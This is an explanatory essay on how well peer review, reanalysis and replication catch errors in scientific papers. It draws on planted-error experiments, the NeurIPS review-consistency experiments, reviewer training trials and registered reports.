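# How well peer review and replication catch expert error

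## How error correction supports trust in experts, and how it is measured

Scientific error correction is how researchers find and fix mistakes in one another's work. In peer review, specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. After publication, other researchers may redo the calculations from the original data or repeat the study with new data. If someone finds a serious fault, the journal can correct or retract the paper.

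In the talk *Towards a more self-correcting science*, the psychologist Vazire attributes some of the public's trust in science to its reputation for self-correction, then asks what evidence there is that scientists prioritize it. *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that correction does not always happen by default.

### Why a layperson may defer

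Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that such a belief can be rational, because the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson's reasons are about the expert, for instance that she has carried out the necessary inquiry, and are not themselves evidence for the claim. They can be good reasons even if the layperson could never conduct the inquiry, judge its merits or understand its results. Hardwig thought that people who insisted on checking everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who deferred to experts.

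That leaves the question of why anyone should think the expert's inquiry was sound. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Among fellow experts he thought such faults mattered less, because biased or dishonest peers "will be found out". A good deal hangs on that remark, since it connects error correction to deference. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

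1. People who are competent to find a mistake in the expert's work examine it.
2. If the work contained a serious mistake, they would have a good chance of finding it.
3. When they find one, they say so where outsiders can learn of it.
4. Nobody has reported a serious mistake in this work.

When people check a paper and report no serious mistake, it is less likely to contain one than it seemed before they looked. How much less likely depends on how many people checked, how often they find the mistakes that are there, and whether they publish what they find. If nobody has examined the paper, a lack of reported mistakes is not evidence that it is sound.

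Hardwig himself gives a reason for doubt when he observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only if the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. He also describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors and notes that many of them would not know how a given number in it was produced. Experts are laypeople about most of what they use, including parts of their own papers.

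In *Science Without Trust*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2025) replies to Hardwig and others that scientists can work together without trusting one another. He defines trusting a colleague's report as acting on the assumption that the colleague has good reasons for it, and relying on the report as assuming only that the colleague is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager, for example, relies on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Machery sets the lay public aside, but the distinction seems useful there too. Someone who merely relies on experts can tolerate a fair number of errors, provided that somebody catches the ones that matter.

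Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that a high school education and web access are enough to judge whether experts answer to their peers. Her warning signs include refusing to share data for no good reason, describing methods in too little detail for others to replicate them, going to the press before going to other experts, and repeating a claim after a public refutation without replying to it. In her example of the last sign, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a paleontologist lists a series of fossil ancestors of whales, and the first speaker repeats the claim. Even a listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the speaker hasn't answered the paleontologist. Such signs show whether an expert is open to correction, but they are little help in measuring how often correction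 succeeds, since a scientist can share every file, answer every critic, and still be wrong without anyone noticing.

A harder case is the one in which experts disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between them:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each handles the other's objections;
- the agreement of further experts;
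- appraisals by third parties, including credentials;
- interests and biases;
- past track records.

He suggests that track records may be the best of these. Even a novice who can't calculate when an eclipse will occur can see whether it arrives on the predicted day. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, is more pessimistic about whether novices reliably reach better justified beliefs by judging the testifiers.

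For error correction, the most useful part of Goldman's paper is his treatment of agreement. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. A listener who hears this should multiply the odds on H by two ratios:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H false)

The first ratio measures the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second ratio equal 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

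Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The dispute matters less for catching errors, because a second checker who only repeats the first one's verdict cannot find what the first one missed, whatever their agreement may indicate about the first checker's standing.

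### From manuscript to retraction

Authors submit a manuscript, an editor sends it to a few reviewers, and the editor uses their advice to decide whether to reject it, ask for changes or publish it. After publication, readers may recheck the paper or repeat the study. A reader who finds a problem can write to the authors or the journal, and the editor may wait for the authors' institution to investigate. The editor can then leave the paper alone, correct it or retract it. Journals can also attach an "expression of concern" to warn readers when the evidence is still inconclusive. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* includes a workflow for these decisions that follows guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals.

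Researchers have used the words for checks after publication loosely. The Center for Open Science, which has run several large checking projects, admits that some of its own "reproducibility projects" collected new data, which most people would call replication. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) settles on three meanings:

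- **Reproducibility**: the same data and the same analysis give the reported result again.
- **Robustness**: the same data still support the claim under other reasonable analyses.
- **Replicability**: new data that test the same claim support it.

According to the University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, a large study of the social and behavioral sciences published in *Nature* in April 2026 separates the terms in the same way. Success on one check does not guarantee success on another, because a result can be identical every time someone runs the code and still fail to appear in a new sample. The Center for Open Science also distinguishes credible findings from true ones, since a credible finding is worth taking seriously but may still be wrong.

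A correction notice amends a paper that otherwise stands. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Corrections and Version Control* requires one for errors of fact that someone should have recognized at the time of publication. It excludes matters of debate and changes in scientific understanding, so a failed replication would not by itself oblige a journal to attach a notice to the original paper. Some publishers name these notices according to who made the mistake. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals* uses "corrigendum" for an author's mistake and "erratum" for the journal's.

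A retraction is a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. COPE's 2019 guidelines describe retraction as a way to correct the literature, but recommend issuing a correction instead if the main findings are still reliable. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE has since extended its advice to cover paper mills (businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts or authorship), unverifiable authors and undisclosed use of AI.

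Two further measures of a checker are detection rate and precision. The detection rate, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of the errors present that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the checker's reported errors that are real. If a paper contains ten errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, four of them real, the detection rate is 40% and the precision is 50%. Each figure means little without the other, because a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have a detection rate of 100% without helping anyone tell which sentences were wrong.

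Precision is easier to measure than the detection rate, because someone can judge each reported problem individually. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing how many errors a paper contains, and nobody knows that for an ordinary paper. Researchers therefore run planted-error experiments, in which they put known mistakes into a paper and count how many the checkers report. The result applies to the kind of mistake they planted.

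### Four kinds of error

A single detection rate can mislead because checkers need different things to detect different kinds of error. Calculation errors include misplaced decimals and bugs in code. Design and analysis errors include missing control groups and statistical tests that do not suit the data. False positives are apparent effects that come from chance, often combined with selective reporting. Fabrication is the invention of data. The table shows who could, in principle, catch each kind.

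| Error | Reviewers reading the manuscript | Same data, same analysis | Same data, other analyses | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | Only if the printed numbers conflict | Yes | Often | Indirectly |
| Flawed design or analysis | Yes, if the paper describes the methods fully | No, the rerun repeats the flaw | Flawed analysis yes, flawed design rarely | Only if the new study avoids the flaw |
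| False positive | Rarely | No | Sometimes, if the result hangs on one choice | Yes, with a large enough study |
| Fabrication | Rarely | Sometimes, if the raw data look wrong | Sometimes, for the same reason | The claim may fail, with no sign of why |

False positives escape reviewers because reviewers usually can't tell how many tests a researcher ran. Many fields treat a result as statistically significant when its p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme if there were no effect, falls below 0.05. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). A commentary from the public radio station KNKX (2014) points out that papers rarely list the analyses that did not work out, so reviewers can only guess how many there were.

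Fabrication is hard for reviewers to see because they assume the data are real. They concentrate on study design and trust that researchers did what they describe, according to Public Health Post's *Trust and Verify*. People who catch invented data have often had access to it. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel told a colleague that a study of generosity and the financial crisis had worked well. The colleague was already suspicious and found inconsistencies in the data, as Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists* recounts. But access helps only if someone checks the data. Machery quotes the head of a laboratory who stopped reviewing a junior researcher's original data after the first exciting results, and later learned that the researcher had made the data up.

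Replication is the broadest of the checks because new data can count against a claim whatever the original fault was. But a failed replication does not identify the cause, which takes further work to find. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) lists causes ranging from simple mistakes and methodological errors to bias and fraud. It adds that some failures involve no error and reveal a previously unknown source of variation.

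### How many errors get past several checks

Suppose an error has to get past several checks, and the checks catch it with probabilities d₁, d₂ and so on. If the catches are independent, meaning that the chance of a catch at one check is the same whatever happened at the others, the share of errors that survives all n of them is

S = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

In planted-error experiments, reviewers have each caught about 29% of flaws. At that rate, adding reviewers would turn a mediocre check into a good one. One reviewer would miss 71% of flaws, three together would miss 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 36%, and ten would miss only 3%.

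However, independence is a strong assumption, and the table gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching an easy flaw and a 3% chance of catching a hard one. The average catch rate is still 29%. Three reviewers would now miss 0.45³, or 9%, of the easy flaws and 0.97³, or 91%, of the hard ones, so about 50% of flaws would get past all three. Ten reviewers would still miss 37%, nearly all of them hard.

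| | Independent catches, 29% each | Half easy (55%), half hard (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses | 71% | 71% |
| Three reviewers miss | 36% | 50% |
| Ten reviewers miss | 3% | 37% |

A flaw that one reviewer has missed is more likely to be hard to spot, so the second reviewer's chance of catching it falls from 29% to 19%, and the third's falls to 12% if the second misses it too. These are correlated errors, mistakes that several checkers tend to miss or make together, and the same problem arises with AI reviewers whose misses overlap. Whenever some flaws are harder to catch than others, more survive review than if the reviewers' misses were independent. With two reviewers, the additional share that survives equals the variance of the catch probability across flaws.

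The remedy is a check with different weaknesses. Suppose one of the three reviewers is replaced by a check with the opposite profile, which catches hard flaws with probability 0.55 and easy ones with probability 0.03. The new check is no better on average than the reviewer it replaces, but the share of flaws that survives drops from 50% to 31%, lower than if the three reviewers caught flaws independently. Recalculating results from the raw data might serve as this check for slips that no reviewer could see in the manuscript, and replication might do so for false positives.

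The formula treats every catch as the end of the error, which overstates how well review works, since authors can submit a rejected manuscript unchanged to another journal. It still gives a rough idea of how much passing review should raise a layperson's trust in a paper. Suppose that one manuscript in five has a serious flaw, and that reviewers never reject a sound one. If 36% of the flawed manuscripts get through, about 8% of the papers that pass are flawed. If 50% get through, about 11% are flawed. If the flaws in a field are all of the hard kind, 19% of the papers that pass are flawed, compared with 20% of manuscripts before review.

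## What peer reviewers catch before publication

The estimate that a reviewer catches about 29% of flaws comes from planted-error experiments at medical journals. Whether that is a poor result depends partly on what material reviewers normally see and how long they spend on it.

### How a manuscript moves through review

An editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it without consulting anyone, which journals call desk rejection. Competition for space can be severe. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, writes in *Peer Review* that the journal received about 6,000 papers a year and published about 8% of them.

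A paper that gets past the editor typically goes to two to four reviewers, according to *How did that make it through peer review?* (2016), an essay by a working scientist. A single manuscript may combine unfamiliar anatomy, distant field sites and several statistical techniques, and the reviewers are very unlikely to include an expert on each. Editors also have little basis for predicting who will review well. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers at a specialty journal with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics or critical appraisal (the assessment of a study's methods) predicted the ratings.

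Reviewers are mostly unpaid. In single-blind review, they know who wrote the paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. Each reviewer writes a report that lists criticisms and usually recommends acceptance, revision or rejection. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms and counted about nine per report. In a trial at the *BMJ*, reviewers without special training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, according to the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

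The editor makes the decision, with the reviewers' reports as advice. In simulations from *Does peer review identify the best papers*, editors can offset some of the effects of unreliable reviewing by desk-rejecting weak papers and not simply counting the reviewers' votes. If the editor asks for revision, the authors change the manuscript and answer the criticisms. The editor may then consult the same reviewers or new ones. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, argue against bringing in new reviewers at this stage because they often raise fresh concerns or object to changes the first reviewers asked for.

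Reviewers mostly work from the manuscript. They usually don't have the raw data, so they can't catch errors visible only there. HowStuffWorks gives this lack of data as a reason reviewers so seldom detect fabrication. Authors did submit source code with 74% of the papers that Kim and colleagues examined, but reviewers short of time often don't inspect it.

Reviewers may not check even the mathematics in a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked its 2021 reviewers to rate their confidence in their assessments from 1 to 5. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the form. A reviewer who chose 3 was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details, and only a rating of 5 required the reviewer to have done so.

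### What they find when someone plants the errors

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues sent the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They had put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it. Of the 203 reviewers who replied, about two-thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found a median of two errors, according to HowStuffWorks. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If every reviewer had an independent 25% chance of catching each error, only 10% would miss all eight, and even fewer would if some errors were easier to catch than others but the average chance stayed the same. So some reviewers were probably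 much worse than average, or read less closely.

The 29% figure comes from the largest of these experiments. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomized trials, all about ways of organizing clinical work, disguised their origins, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers for the *BMJ* then received the papers one at a time, several months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) examines which errors the 607 reviewers found.

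| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors counted | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 3.4 | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 2 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | fewer | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | fewer | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomization, a flawed way of deciding which patients receive which treatment. It was the error they reported most often in all three papers. They were poor at noticing errors related to the study's context. This is some evidence that some flaws are harder to catch than others, as in the example above, and that a second reviewer will tend to find the same flaws as the first.

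Reviewers may be even worse at catching small inconsistencies. In another study, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, according to an editorial summarized in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*.

Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers that the papers were part of a study and did not pay them, which may have made them try less hard. But in Godlee's experiment, reviewers who did not know they were taking part in research did not perform noticeably differently from the others. Volunteers may be better than average reviewers. Only 48% of the eligible reviewers joined the *BMJ* trial, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed, on average 2.11 against 2.67.

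Reviewers also look harder for errors when they don't like the result. Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment worked, and 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each assessed one version. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* reports that reviewers found about twice as many errors in the version with no difference between treatments (0.85 against 0.41 per reviewer). They also rated the positive version's methods higher, although the two methods sections were identical. This bias works against peer review's aim of catching false positives.

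### Whether reviewers stop at a fatal flaw

The best-known objection to these experiments came from Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who took part in one. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalls receiving a paper from the *BMJ* with eight planted errors. She replied that it was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She suspects that many reviewers did much the same, in which case a low count shows only that they chose not to spend more time on a paper they already considered unpublishable. Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

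Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than those who did not. In a study by Schroter and colleagues, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers identified the biased randomization, compared with under 40% of those who did not. In Baxt's study, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revision found 30%, and the few who would have accepted the paper found 17%. These results are evidence against the idea that most missed errors were ones reviewers noticed but didn't list because they had already decided to reject the paper. If that were the reason, reviewers who wanted revision should have listed more errors, since they had every reason to say what needed fixing.

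Finding more faults is a reason to reject a paper, so we should expect some such pattern. Greenhalgh may well be right about the reviewers who rejected the paper, and their true detection rate is probably higher than the recorded one. But her explanation doesn't work for the others, who had not given up on the paper and still missed most of its faults.

Greenhalgh also complains that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as spotting errors when it is really a matter of judgment. The reviewers do look better by that standard. Of those who later reviewed at least one more paper, 70% correctly recommended rejecting the first, and an editor doesn't need a complete list of faults to reject a paper.

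However, the test papers made rejection unusually easy. A reviewer who has an independent 29% chance of catching each major error has a 95% chance of noticing at least one in a paper with nine, but only a 29% chance if the paper has one. Schroter and colleagues say that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive papers as poor as these. For an ordinary paper with one serious mistake, the detection rate seems a better guide than the rejection rate.

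Real reviews offer a rough check on these figures. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised a similar point for about 26% of the first reviewer's criticisms. If the two worked independently, that share would also estimate the second reviewer's detection rate, much as ecologists estimate a lake's fish population from the number of tagged fish in a second catch. The share is close to 29%, though this may be partly luck. Many criticisms are matters of opinion rather than errors, obvious faults raise the overlap, and editors lower it when they choose reviewers with different expertise.

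### Training, blinding and signed reports

Many reviewers would like more help. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a survey in which 56% said there was too little guidance on how to review and 68% thought formal training would be useful. The *BMJ* experiment tested whether such training helps.

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of training, a second group a self-taught package, and a third group nothing. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group, a gain of at most about one error out of nine. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the differences had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Editors also scored the reviews from 1 to 5. The self-taught group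 scored 0.29 higher than the untrained group on the second paper, but the researchers had decided in advance that editors would care only about a difference of 0.4 or more.

The training's clearest effect was on reviewers' recommendations. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and a similar gap remained on the third paper. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show whether the training improved reviewers' judgment or just made them harsher.

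*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four randomized trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with a total of 616 reviewers, and finds no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied considerably between trials, and the risk of bias from dropouts was high in all four.

Longer courses may do better. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) followed 80 doctoral students through about 18 weeks of lectures and workshops, in which they reviewed manuscripts under consideration at the *BMJ*. Editors who did not know which reports came first rated the students' reviews 0.36 points higher on average after the course, on a five-point scale. The researchers call this improvement editorially significant. The median gain was 0.5, but the mean was slightly below the 0.4 threshold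 from the earlier trial. They did not show that the students had become as good as the journal's own reviewers.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a comparison group. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, the untrained reviewers who stayed to the end improved by 0.17 points, so practice alone might account for part of the students' gain.

These scores may also partly reflect a review's length. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) padded reviews from NeurIPS 2022 with text that added no information, and people rated the longer versions more highly. But at an emergency medicine journal, reviewers whom editors had rated highly tended to report more of the flaws in a fictitious manuscript, with a correlation of 0.53. A course that raises quality scores has therefore probably helped reviewers find errors, though perhaps not by much. Rohmann and colleagues did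 not plant any errors to check this.

An early trial suggested that hiding authors' names from reviewers could improve their reviews. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990) reports a trial at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in which two reviewers assessed each of 127 manuscripts, one of them without the names. The blinded reviews scored 3.5 out of 5 for quality and the others 3.1, although 27% of the blinded reviewers were not successfully blinded. Later trials were less encouraging. Van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found that neither blinding reviewers nor revealing their identities made a difference that editors would care about. In Godlee's planted-error experiment, blinding did not change how many errors reviewers found, but blinded reviewers were less likely to recommend rejecting the paper.

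This is not very surprising, since a reviewer who doesn't know the author's name still has to spot the biased randomization. Fairness is the better reason for blinding. Aczel and colleagues cite evidence from medical conference abstracts that reviewers who could see authors' affiliations favored prestigious institutions.

Making reviewers sign their reports also had no effect on the number of errors they found in Godlee's experiment. When the *BMJ* later told some reviewers that it might post their signed reports on its website, the quality of the reports hardly changed, but reviewers took longer to write them and many potential reviewers declined. Aczel and colleagues set out arguments for and against signing that journals can reasonably weigh, though they have little to do with how many errors reviewers find. Signing might discourage unprofessional comments and expose conflicts of interest,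 but it could also make junior researchers afraid to criticize powerful ones.

### Statistical reviewers and checklists

A more promising approach is to change who checks a manuscript or what they check. *Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (Cobo et al., 2007) describes a trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. The researchers randomly assigned manuscripts to receive an additional statistical reviewer, a suggestion that the reviewers use reporting checklists, both, or neither. Assessors who did not know the assignments compared the submitted and final versions.

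Adding a statistician raised the quality score by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). For comparison, manuscripts the journal later rejected had started about 15 points below those it accepted. Suggesting a checklist raised the score by only 0.9 points, and the interval included zero. In a later trial at the same journal, an additional reviewer checked manuscripts specifically for missing items. This seemed to improve the papers somewhat, but the result was inconclusive.

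These findings fit the idea that adding a check with different weaknesses from the existing ones is more useful than adding another of the same kind. A statistician is likely to see problems that three clinicians would all miss. It is less clear that the improvement came from catching errors, because the outcome was manuscript quality, and much of that depends on explaining the methods properly.

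Ordinary peer review already catches some problems before publication. Researchers compared the submitted and published versions of 93 reports of randomized trials in the BMC series of medical journals. The changes were fairly small, and most of those that reviewers had requested were improvements. Authors added or clarified details of randomization or blinding in 27 cases and toned down their conclusions in 27. But in 15 cases reviewers asked for analyses that the authors had not planned, so review can increase false positives as well as reduce them.

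The most striking results for a checklist come from COBPeer, an online tool for reviewing reports of randomized trials. Reviewers use it to check eight important parts of CONSORT, the standard reporting guideline for such trials, and whether the authors switched their primary outcome, the main result the trial set out to measure. Researchers recruited 119 early-career scientists who had never reviewed a trial report, gave them a short online training module and had each assess one manuscript with the tool. The researchers then compared these assessments with the usual reviews of the same manuscripts, judging both against the assessments of two experienced reviewers.

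| | With COBPeer | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Incompletely reported items flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Adequately reported items flagged in error | 39% | 23% |
| Switched primary outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unswitched outcomes flagged in error | 23% | 2% |

The beginners found over four times as many reporting gaps as the usual reviewers, but also raised more false alarms. To judge whether that is a good trade, we can use the same kind of ratio that Goldman uses for expert testimony, which here is the chance of a complaint when something is wrong divided by the chance of a complaint when nothing is. For reporting gaps, the ratio is about 2.2 with COBPeer and 0.87 with usual review, where the confidence interval includes 1. A usual reviewer's complaint about one of these items was therefore no evidence that the item was deficient. The usual reviewers missed most switched outcomes, but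 they seldom raised false alarms about them.

The comparison is a little unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check those nine points one by one. Requiring this may be why the tool worked. Aczel and colleagues report that merely reminding medical reviewers to use checklists had no effect on the quality of their reviews, but COBPeer made people answer a question about each item.

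The tool only checks whether a report contains the right information, and an author can fully describe a badly run trial. But switching the primary outcome is serious because it can let authors present a failed trial as a success, and usual review missed 89% of these switches.

### Whether decisions keep flawed papers out

An error that a reviewer spots can still be published unless the editor acts on the report and the authors either accept the decision or fix the problem before submitting the paper elsewhere.

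NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, it had two independent committees review the same 10% or so of its submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted the same 22 papers, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. With so few papers, the true share could plausibly be from about 38% to 62%.

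The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Two committees reviewed each paper, and neither knew that the other was reviewing it. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with the 35% expected if they had made random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Of the committees' 401 combined acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the consistency of its decisions had not noticeably changed.

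Reviewers may be able to recognize bad work even if they disagree about which papers to accept. Rejections were much more consistent than acceptances. A paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48% of the replies described a borderline paper. Committees that accept only a quarter of submissions must reject many sound papers, and they won't always reject the same ones.

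Cortes and Lawrence also concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Among the accepted papers from 2014, reviewers' scores had no relationship with later citations, while among rejected papers there was a weak one. Citations are a doubtful measure here, however, because people can cite a mistaken paper as easily as a correct one. Cortes and Lawrence also point out that consistent judgments aren't necessarily correct. For example, two committees that judged papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly.

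The cases in which only one committee found a serious problem are more relevant to errors. The problems included incorrect proofs, flawed methods, and earlier work that made the paper less original. In 2021, the conference's rule was to accept a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Under this rule, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted. The committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, and the conference eventually accepted both.

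Four out of 203 is a small share, so most of the disagreement was not about fatal errors. But all four papers would have appeared at the conference if only the first committee had reviewed them. They were about 1% of the paired committees' 401 acceptances. At a similar rate, a second committee would have caught fatal flaws in about 20 of the 2,036 accepted papers that had only one committee. Neither experiment can measure how many flaws both committees missed.

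Some journals barely check papers for errors. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent 304 open-access journals, which make papers free to read and often charge authors a fee, versions of a fake paper about a lichen molecule that supposedly slowed the growth of cancer cells. He had given the paper obvious flaws, such as a graph that was supposed to show a stronger effect at higher doses but didn't. By the time he wrote, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 submissions drew comments that identified any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

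The results show that a layperson can't rely on a journal's claim to practice peer review. They don't show that open-access journals in general are worse than subscription journals, because Bohannon took many of his targets from a list of publishers suspected of poor practice and sent the paper to no subscription journals for comparison. Perhaps most worrying, editors at 16 journals accepted the paper even though reviewers had identified its flaws.

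Authors can also submit a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals. The most common destination was AAAI, another major AI conference, which took 72. Its deadline fell six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions, so authors had little time to revise. Many of the 427 were probably good papers that had been unlucky. But in medicine, Smith recalls that Stephen Lock, his predecessor at the *BMJ*, followed up studies that the journal had rejected and found that most were published elsewhere, usually without the changes that its reviewers had suggested.

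Resubmission can greatly increase a flawed paper's chance of being published. Suppose each journal has a 70% chance of rejecting a flawed manuscript, and its authors send it unchanged to one journal after another. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of the first three journals accepts it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. Even if each journal has a 90% chance of rejecting it, the chance is 27%. Independent reviewers within a journal make an error less likely to survive, but independent decisions across journals make it more likely to, because the paper needs only one acceptance. Journals could reduce the problem by passing their reports on to the next journal or by publishing the reports on papers they reject, though researchers whose good papers received bad reviews would have reason to object.

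### Reviewing a study before it has results

By the time reviewers see an ordinary manuscript, the study is over. If they notice that the randomization was biased, the authors can admit it but can't fix it. Registered reports move the main review earlier, when the study is still a plan.

The process has two stages. At stage 1 the authors submit their research question, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Reviewers criticize the plan, the authors revise it, and the editor may grant in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. At stage 2, after the study is done, reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan, labeled any additional analyses as unplanned, and drew conclusions that follow from the results. The psychology journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and many other journals have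 since adopted it.

Reviewing and accepting a study's plan before its results exist prevents reviewers from favoring positive results, the bias that Emerson and colleagues found. It should also reduce false positives, because authors no longer need a significant result to get published and reviewers can see how many tests the authors planned.

Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap arises because researchers often use registered reports for replications, which may start from doubt about the original claim. But even among the registered reports that were not replications, the figure was only 50%. Psychologists' hypotheses are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the lower figure is probably closer to the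 truth, although researchers might also choose the format for their riskier ideas.

In a second study, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers. The assessors rated the registered reports about one point higher, on a scale from −4 to +4, for rigor in methods and analysis. Ratings for novelty and creativity did not clearly differ, although critics had worried that the format would encourage dull research. The assessors could often have guessed which papers were registered reports, and this may have influenced their ratings. Neither study randomly assigned projects to a format, so more careful researchers may simply have been more willing to submit their plans in advance.

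Nobody in either study planted errors in a stage 1 plan to see how many reviewers would catch, and there is no obvious reason why they would catch a higher share than in a finished manuscript. The advantage of stage 1 review is that authors can still act on what reviewers find. Later mistakes, such as a bug in the analysis code or a column of data in the wrong units, are as hard to see at stage 2 as in any other paper.

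## Rechecking the original data and calculations

Other researchers can find some errors in a published paper without collecting new data, such as a bug in the analysis code or a column of data in the wrong units. Sometimes the printed numbers are enough to reveal an error because they are inconsistent with one another. Researchers who have the data can also repeat the original analysis or try other equally reasonable ones.

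### Numbers that cannot be right

Suppose a paper reports that 20 people answered a question on a scale from 1 to 7 and that their average answer was 3.47. Every answer is a whole number, so their total must be too. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No whole number in between could give 3.47, so the paper must contain a mistake.

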